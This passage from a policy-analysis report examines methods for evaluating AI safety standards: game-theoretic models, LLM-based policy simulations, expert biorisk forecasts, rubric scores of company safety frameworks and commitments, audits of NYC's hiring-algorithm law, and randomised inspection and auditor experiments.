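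Compliance also has to be reliable. The developer cuts its own spending only because it is sure the specialist will meet the floor, and Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for anyone who does not. If the rule were poorly enforced, the developer would be less sure of that.

Competition could change the result in either direction, and Laufer and colleagues leave the question open. A specialist with several models to choose from might drop a developer that had cut its safety work. The specialist in the game also cannot make the product less safe than the model it started from, although Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model for performance can weaken its safeguards.

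An evaluator could test the game's predictions if a law bound the companies deploying AI (the specialists) but not the developers. The game predicts that the underlying models would become less safe, specialists would spend more on safety, and products that used to exceed the legal minimum would drop to it. The evaluator can record these predictions as hypotheses before collecting any data. Testing them would require safety scores for the underlying models without added safeguards, scores for the finished products on the same tests, and figures for the specialists' safety spending, all from before and after the law. If products gathered at the minimum while the underlying models stayed as safe as before, the specialists would be cutting back for some other reason. The comparison group could be models sold mainly to industries outside the law, though these would be hard to find if developers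 sell one model to every industry.

### Simulating combinations of policies

Real policy packages have many more parts than two floors. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) searched through packages of measures against three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the measures. The 31 for political manipulation can be combined into 2³¹ possible packages, or just over two billion.

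The simulation starts with three short stories about each harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrites each story as if a given package of measures were in force. A second model, adjusted to match ratings from members of the public, then scores the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The estimate of harm reduction is a weighted average:

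harm reduction = 0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in number affected

If a package lowered severity from 4 to 3 and the number affected from 4 to 3.5, it would score 0.65 + 0.175, or about 0.83. The overall score adds public support and subtracts cost, using weights the user chooses. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best-scoring packages, searches for good packages without trying all two billion.

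The public support score is people's rating of a measure's priority, from 1 to 3, multiplied by their agreement with it, from 1 to 7. Asking news publishers to be open about their use of AI scored 19.74 out of 21, and the experts put it in the cheapest category. Better teaching of digital literacy in schools scored 18.04, but the experts put it in the most expensive category. Legal action against news organisations that spread fake news scored 13.92, and at least one expert considered it unworkable. The experts were the researchers themselves, and they agreed only moderately about costs.

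The algorithm chose a few cheap and popular measures when harm reduction, cost and support had equal weight, but many more when harm reduction had the most weight. Policymakers can use this comparison to see how much a preferred package depends on values rather than facts.

The method's weak point is the step in which a language model rewrites the stories. A model told to describe a world with labels on AI-generated news will quite likely describe labels that work, and it may leave out publishers who ignore the rule or readers who ignore the labels. Any adoption, compliance or change in practice occurs only within a few hundred words of fiction. Barnett and colleagues state that their scores track perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they present the method as a way to pick out policies for further study. Researchers could check the method by running it on older policies whose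 effects have already been measured. The ratings of public support are easier to defend, because they are meant to measure opinion.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Experts can also estimate the effect of safeguards directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on how safeguards would affect biological risk, answered by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the questions and results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

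Respondents first estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it again assuming that AI had enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and then for the same situation with safeguards in place. Under the AI safeguards, companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and frontier developers would have to keep their models' weights private. The other safeguard was a legal requirement in major economies for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

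The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make the virus, and to 0.4 percent if both sets of safeguards were also in place. By these medians, the safeguards would remove roughly nine tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

That is a large effect, but it is for a package of measures, one of which is not an AI standard. A legislator deciding only on rules for AI companies could not tell from the combined figure how much those rules would achieve on their own. The experts also assumed the safeguards were in place, so their estimates leave out the chance that companies would ignore the rules or that developers in other countries would release similar models.

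A conditional forecast, such as the probability of an epidemic if governments require screening, doesn't show how much screening would reduce the risk. Governments might require screening only after a frightening near miss, in which case the world with screening would be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to screening. Or the governments that required it might be unusually competent and better at stopping outbreaks generally. Forecasters' beliefs about these confounders can affect their answers. A survey can reduce the problem by asking people to imagine two worlds that are identical except for the safeguard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that covered several scenarios for AI progress, and describes this approach as only partially identifying the additional risk from rapid progress.

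Forecasts can also be used to estimate k, the harm per point on a proxy measure, for harms that have never happened. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines a simple risk model with historical cases and expert judgement. Its proxy is the share of science graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. If AI raised that share by 10 percentage points and also helped with planning attacks, the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. This makes k about 0.085 percentage points of annual risk per point on the proxy. Six experts and five top forecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians.

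### Checking forecasts against results

Nobody will be able to check the epidemic forecasts soon, because such epidemics are too rare. The chance of going ten years without one is 88 percent if the annual risk is 1.25 percent, and 96 percent if it is 0.4 percent.

Evaluators can, however, check the accuracy of the same kinds of forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert had also said this ability would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, so the error concerned something the experts considered important.

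In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the group with AI would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

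The experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work, so an evaluator can't correct for these errors by adjusting all forecasts in the same direction. Expertise in the subject did not obviously help. The median virologist expected 40 percent of the group with AI to succeed, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) expected 16 percent. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

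The forecasters also disagreed widely, which a median does not show. The middle half of forecasts for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's predictions. The range narrowed considerably, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In Delphi studies, experts similarly give anonymous ratings, see how the group answered, and revise. Agreement reached this way may come from better information or from people moving towards the crowd. These forecasters saw the results and the predictions at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

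Parry and colleagues also asked how different results in a future trial would change the forecasts. The median forecast for a major outbreak was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with AI succeeded, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. This gives a k of about 0.02 percentage points of risk for each percentage point of success, roughly a quarter of the figure from the bioterrorism report. The two sources define success and outbreak differently, so they need not contradict each other. But an evaluator who used the bioterrorism report's figure could credit the same safeguard with preventing about four times as many epidemics as one who used the figure from Parry and colleagues.

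### Using models and forecasts to choose what to measure

Formal models and expert forecasts offer hypotheses about a standard's effects, but neither measures those effects, so neither can prove that a standard works. Laufer and colleagues proved that a weak minimum standard can lower safety under their assumptions, but a proof cannot establish that those assumptions hold in the AI industry. Forecasts record what informed people expect, and those people may all be relying on the same limited evidence.

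Defenders of these methods can reply that they give evaluators a better way to choose hypotheses than guessing. Forecasters may be able to rank risks correctly even when their estimates are inaccurate. During an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, experts' monthly predictions varied in accuracy, but they correctly identified the area at highest risk in December, according to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*. The laboratory trial is a reason not to rely too heavily on forecasts, since the median forecaster expected a clear advantage for the group with AI and the trial found none. Forecasts are perhaps more useful for showing where experts disagree. If experts differ 200-fold about a risk, a study that narrows the range would add more than one that confirms what everybody already believes. How much weight forecasts should get depends on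 what other evidence is available.

Models are better at exposing side effects that nobody had thought to measure. The hypothetical outside-testing rule might lead developers to fix more faults beforehand, but the free-riding in Laufer and colleagues' game suggests that a developer might instead cut its own testing because it expects the outsiders to catch whatever it misses. Both could happen, at different companies or for different kinds of fault. If developers cut their own testing, the outsiders would find many serious faults, and an evaluator who counted only those findings might conclude that the rule was working well. To tell the two effects apart, the evaluator would also have to record how many hours developers spend on their own testing, starting before the rule takes effect.

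## Scoring what companies promise, disclose and do

Outsiders can seldom observe an AI company's internal practices, so several groups of researchers have scored what companies publish. They write a rubric, a list of criteria with a rule for awarding points on each, and search documents for evidence that a company meets the criteria. Their scores cover most of the steps from adopting a standard to changing practice: what companies promise, what they say they have done, whether they obey a law, and how they respond when outsiders find a fault.

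### Scoring written promises

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, has scored all twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks).

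Each framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework does not address the criterion, and 50 means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores.

Of the twelve company frameworks scored, Anthropic's came first with 34 percent, OpenAI's had 33, and Cohere's came last with 8. The median was 18. Ten frameworks scored at least 50 percent on how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But nine scored zero for processes to discover unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. The median for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

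The scores are low partly because the benchmark draws on practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34 percent measures how closely its framework meets that benchmark, not how much risk the framework removes. To show what is feasible now, they also scored a hypothetical framework that combines the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies, and it got 54 percent.

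That figure is probably a little too high, because the highest of twelve scores on a criterion is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. In addition, the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to do what they have written.

The scores also depend on the weights, which Stelling and colleagues set by judging how important each criterion is, since nobody has data on which criteria reduce risk. Someone who thinks committees and risk officers make little difference could reasonably leave governance out. The table shows what happens to the top five if the other three headings count equally.

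| Company | Published score | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic if governance counts for less than about 19 percent of the total, instead of 25. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, drops from third place to fifth. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is another reason to treat G42's third place with some caution. All twelve frameworks fall far short of the benchmark whatever the weights, because no company reached 50 percent under any heading.

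A good score is also weak evidence that a promise is useful. A company earns points for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The company may not keep its promise, either. xAI promised to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

### An index that mixes promises with practice

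The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, above all from AI. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, which includes plans for keeping very advanced AI under control
- governance and accountability
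- information sharing

The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, partly through a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are hard to use for evaluating a standard because they combine promises, such as a framework, with practices, such as testing before release, and outcomes, such as a lawsuit over a user's death. A company could improve its framework, have a serious incident and end up with the same grade. A few indicators are only loosely related to safety, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

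The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the seven agreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because their customers can add the safety controls they need. Reviewers with other views might well have graded Mistral higher, but they would not have graded xAI or DeepSeek much higher unless they also excused those companies' lack of published safety work.

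The two scorings rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. Meta is one point ahead in SaferAI's ranking, while the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead, with 2.01 grade points to Meta's 1.32. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scope. They read only the frameworks, and Meta's contains firmer commitments about modelling risks and monitoring released models. Other assessments also count safety research and model cards. Both rankings can be right, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the Seoul commitments improved frameworks should use SaferAI's, which is narrower.

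The institute keeps most indicators the same so that readers can follow a company over time, but it added two for this edition, on safety incidents and military use. The new indicators may therefore account for part of any change since the previous edition, such as xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh.

### Weakened pledges to pause

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone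 could verify.

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of some frameworks and found that commitments had become weaker or less specific. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The August version says only that xAI "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set one danger level at roughly double the rate of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The next version refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. It also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

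If one company lowers its safeguards, clauses about competitors in the other companies' frameworks may allow them to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has defended flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company's business. If the company can withdraw the pledge shortly before then, the pledge may never affect its behavior. xAI's history gives this worry some support. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. A month later, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

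There are more innocent explanations for a change of wording. The company may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or it may have simplified the public document and kept its internal rules. Anthropic published a long explanation when it removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues criticise xAI and Google DeepMind for making changes without a clear justification, which leaves outsiders unable to tell learning from retreat. (Anthropic's 34 percent is for the version before the removal.)

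A company can improve its compliance score by dropping promises it is about to break. Suppose it has made ten promises and will keep only eight. If it deletes the other two before breaking them, it scores eight out of eight instead of eight out of ten, though its behavior is the same. Evaluators need to keep the original list and count deleted promises separately from fulfilled ones.

### The White House commitments

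The best study of whether companies kept their promises covers an older set, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count.

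The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. Companies did worst on securing model weights, which a thief could use to run the model. They averaged 17 percent on this, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's results section gives different averages, 53.3 percent overall and 22.9 percent for weight security. For weight security, the 17 percent figure fits the company scores better. Three companies earned two of the three available points and eleven earned none, so the other two presumably earned one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 17 percent.

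Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. Two people awarding points at random, at about the average rate, would agree half the time, so the researchers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The whole team then settled the 117 disputed scores by discussion.

That is about seven disputed indicators per company, each worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored highest, at 83.3, 80.0, 76.7 and 73.3 percent. A single indicator separates each from the next, so their order means very little. The gap of 18 indicators between Microsoft and Apple is much too large to attribute to the coding.

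Vague commitments caused many of the disputes. For example, the companies had promised to protect children, without any definition of what this involved. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company was also undermining them. A stricter rule would have lowered the scores of big companies most, because they have more products that could conflict with their commitments.

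The coders handled commitments that did not apply to a company in two ways. Companies that make no audio or image models earned full marks for watermarking the output of such models, which is partly why watermarking had the highest average, 92.2 percent. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 83.9 percent. But companies that largely do not develop models, and so have few weights to protect, could score zero for weight security. If a company scored 11 out of 30, or 37 percent, and four of those points were for watermarks it had no use for, leaving out those four indicators would lower its score to 7 out of 26, or 27 percent.

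Yes-or-no indicators require coders to make only one decision about each, but a company that ran one outside test may get the same point as a company that ran fifty. SaferAI's seven levels let coders record such differences but require finer judgement. A framework that "partially" addresses a criterion gets 25 percent and one that "moderately" addresses it gets 50, so a small disagreement over which word applies can double the score.

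### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a company no point if they found no public evidence, even though it might have done the work without publishing anything. If companies publish only true claims, then roughly:

score = share of requirements met × share of those that the company discloses

The 17 percent score for weight security could mean that companies met 17 percent of the requirements and disclosed everything, or that they met all of them and disclosed only 17 percent. The score is therefore a lower bound on compliance, and only if the companies' statements are accurate.

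Companies can fairly object that they did not promise to publish most of this. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required publication. Companies may also have good reasons not to publish. A detailed account of how OpenAI guards its weights would help someone steal them, and companies do not have the right to release some of the information they share with governments.

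Wang and colleagues accept that companies may be complying in private. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these commitments with much publicity and have said that they support transparency. They add that at least one company earned each of the weight-security points, which suggests that the others could say more without endangering anything. This is a good argument for expecting disclosure, but the score still does not measure security. Meta scored zero, for example, but readers cannot tell from that score how well it protects its weights.

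Stelling and colleagues give a different answer for frameworks. They chose criteria that they believe a company ought to document publicly. A framework exists partly so that outsiders can hold the company to it, so a company with excellent but unpublished procedures has still written an inadequate framework. This makes a score of zero for missing information easier to defend here. The score misleads only readers who take it as a description of what the company does. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot determine what a company does without independent audits, which need the kind of access that only inside assessments have.

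Scoring undisclosed practices as failures is most misleading in comparisons over time, because many standards require disclosure. Suppose companies meet 60 percent of a rubric's requirements but disclose only half of what they do, so they score 30 percent. If a new law then makes them disclose 90 percent, their score rises to 54 percent. An evaluator could easily conclude that companies were meeting nearly twice as many requirements, even though their safety practices had not changed.

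The scores may also affect what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. It would be good if this led companies to test more, but they could also raise their grades by writing more about the tests they already run.

Coders could better separate silence from noncompliance by recording three results instead of two: evidence that the company complied, evidence that it did not, and no evidence. They could then report compliance as a range. If a company met 12 of 30 indicators, failed 6 and said nothing about 12, its compliance would lie between 40 and 80 percent. The range is wide, but it would show how much of a low score came from silence. A law that only increased disclosure would narrow the range without necessarily raising both ends.

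### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's experience suggests that compliance with a law can be as hard to measure as compliance with a voluntary commitment, even when the law carries penalties. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited every year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the audit and post a notice for applicants with the job listing.

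In *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

The 95 percent of employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. According to Legal Reader, employers are free to decide whether the law covers their systems, and an employer without a covered tool has nothing to publish. Nobody outside the companies knew how many of the 391 employers used such a tool. With 18 audits published, compliance would be 46 percent if one in ten did and 9 percent if half did.

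The students may also have missed some audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They collected 116 and describe extensive difficulties in finding them. An audit that trained researchers struggle to find is little help to a job applicant, so whether it counts as published may hardly matter for the law's purposes.

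The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), says the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one.

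An evaluator who relied on the department's records would have concluded that almost all employers were obeying the law. The 17 cases are only potential violations, and some may involve employers the law does not cover. Even so, a gap this large shows that official enforcement figures can be a poor measure of compliance. The comptroller's office said in a release, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), that the department had difficulty spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor their audits.

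The city has promised improvements, as the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* indicates. If it keeps that promise, recorded violations may rise sharply even if employers' compliance stays the same or improves. Repeating the auditors' review with the same method on a new sample of companies would be a better way to track compliance over time.

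These counts also don't measure whether hiring has become fairer, which is the law's purpose. An employer can publish an audit that shows a large racial gap and keep using the tool. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. That comes closer to measuring the outcome, but the study will not by itself show what Local Law 144 changed.

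### How companies respond to outside findings

Tests by outsiders can reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for signs that companies act on them. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

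Most findings did not call for a response. Casper and colleagues classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 percent), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

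To count as having responded, a company must have taken a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have documented the measure publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that fixed the fault within a day of reading a report but never mentioned the fix would count among the 154, as would one that announced the fix without crediting the evaluators.

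The objection that companies may act without saying so therefore applies at least as strongly here as it does to the White House commitments. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 faults, the share with no response at all would be 43 percent. Casper and colleagues allow for this by concluding only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify, which would hold even if developers had fixed every fault without saying so. They recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

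The strict definition also has a benefit. When a company writes that it changed a safeguard because of a particular report, that is some evidence that the report caused the change. None of the other scores includes such evidence. It is still only the company's word, though, and the company might soon have found the same fault without the report.

A public response does not prove that the repair worked either. In 2026 OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5, and that its own campaigns with external red teams had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. The UK AI Security Institute could not run the tests needed to check this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Evaluators would benefit most from a record of whether the original attack still succeeded when outsiders repeated it after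 the fix. This would reveal both unannounced repairs and failed ones.

Casper and colleagues also documented some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Policy improves safety more slowly than direct repairs do, and policymakers had almost no time to respond to the newest findings, from August 2026.

The 86 percent could be a baseline for evaluating a rule that requires companies to respond. It is not the failure rate of any standard, because the study did not test such a rule. If California adopted the hypothetical outside-testing rule and added a duty to respond publicly, researchers could apply the same definition before and after. They would also need to repeat the tests, since a duty to publish would raise the number of documented responses even if companies repaired no more faults than before.

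### What companies would have done anyway

None of these scores estimates the effect of a standard, because none is compared with an estimate of what the score would have been without the standard. For example, all sixteen companies earned the White House point for reporting their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly encourage this, as a company wants customers to know what its product can do. The commitments therefore probably had almost no effect on that score.

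The study could also include things that companies did before they had promised anything. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an automated one that covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, although the first seven companies signed in July of that year and Apple signed in July 2024. Including actions from before the signature is reasonable in a study of compliance, since a company that already has a bug bounty does not need to start another, but a study of effects should treat them as part of the baseline.

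Comparing companies within the sample does little to show whether the commitments changed their behavior. The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average and the next eight 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap a selection effect. The sample also contains no companies that declined to sign.

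SaferAI's scores have the same gap, since they don't show what companies would have done without the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had a framework before the Seoul summit, so the commitments may account for little of its 34 percent score. Cohere's framework scored only 8 percent, but that entire score is due to the commitments if Cohere would otherwise have published nothing.

In New York, it is easier to guess what employers would have done without the law. Few would volunteer statistics on how their hiring software treats different races, so the law probably caused most of the 116 published audits. Counting compliance gives a close estimate of a rule's effect when hardly anyone would have complied without it. But this count measures only the law's effect on publishing audits, and whether hiring became fairer remains unknown.

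Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for instance six months after making it, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. Such reports would help, but companies have an incentive to credit their commitments for actions they would have taken anyway. Researchers could get better evidence from a difference-in-differences study, using the same rubric to score signatories and similar non-signatories before and after the signing date.

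Existing scores are not quite suitable for measuring change over time. SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered all of a company's public documents, while the newer ones cover only frameworks, so the difference between them would reflect both changes in the companies and the change in scope. Old scores are also difficult to reconstruct because companies often retire documents or make them hard to find on their websites, so the baseline for the next standard should include saved copies of these documents.

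## Randomised experiments

The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored higher than those that signed later, but the early signers may already have been more careful. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who has to follow a standard.

### Why random assignment removes selection effects

Suppose 20 developers can choose whether to adopt an outside-testing standard, and ten do. Without the standard, outsiders would have tested 50 percent of the adopters' models and 30 percent of the others'. If the standard adds 10 percentage points, the adopters end up at 60 percent and the others stay at 30. The gap is 30 points, but 20 of those would have been there anyway:

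gap between the groups = effect of the standard + gap without the standard

Now suppose a lottery picks the ten developers. Each group will on average contain the same mix of keen and reluctant developers, so outsiders would test about 40 percent of the models in either group without the standard. The last term is then zero on average, and the gap is an estimate of the effect. The lottery also balances confounders that nobody has thought of, because a random draw is unrelated to them.

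The evaluator must still compare the full groups that the lottery formed, even if some developers ignore the standard. The developers that comply are probably keener, so comparing only them with the control group (the group without the standard) would bring back the selection effect.

California is unlikely to draw lots over which companies must obey SB 53, since companies could reasonably object that the law should treat competitors alike. Parts of a standard are easier to randomise:

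- The order of inspections. A regulator that can inspect only a few companies a year can draw the order at random, and the companies still waiting serve as the control group.
- Who chooses and pays the auditor.
- The wording of a requirement. Researchers can send compliance officers different drafts of the same rule and compare what each officer would do.
- A single required safeguard, which a developer can switch on for some users or products and not for others.

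### Random safety inspections in California

Regulators usually inspect workplaces after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, although the inspections did not cause them. Injury rates also tend to fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes. Ordinary inspections can therefore look harmful when a study compares inspected workplaces with others, and helpful when it compares the same workplaces before and after inspection.

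From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 eligible workplaces that the regulator had not chosen. Each was paired with the one closest in size in the same industry and region.

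The study used workers' compensation claims, because an inspection does not change anyone's reasons for filing them, rather than the injury logs that employers have to keep. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order employers to fill them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) gave an example from the late 1980s, when OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled.

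Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at inspected workplaces compared with the controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The published intervals are wide. Converted from logarithms, they are roughly 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for costs. The reduction seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

There was no sign that inspections harmed the businesses. About 4.4 percent of inspected firms and 5.6 percent of controls had closed by 2006. The estimate for employment ranged from a fall of 0.5 percent to a rise of 5.8 percent, so "no detectable job loss" is a fair description. The estimate for sales is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of 8 percent.

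Levine told Congress that the two groups were on average identical except for the luck of a coin flip, but the US Department of Labor's CLEAR, which reviews the quality of such studies, classed the study as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they could not identify the firms that were on the list but not drawn. They built a control group by matching instead, and it might have included firms that Cal/OSHA had drawn but that inspectors, who had some discretion, never visited. CLEAR was satisfied, however, that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

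This seems right, and Cal/OSHA could easily have prevented the problem. An AI regulator that plans random inspections should keep the full list of eligible companies, the date of each draw and a record of any company that inspectors skipped.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must be audited every year by a private firm that they choose and pay themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when plants lose control over the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

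The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, and a random draw had put 233 of them under a new system:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
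- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution under the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining it.

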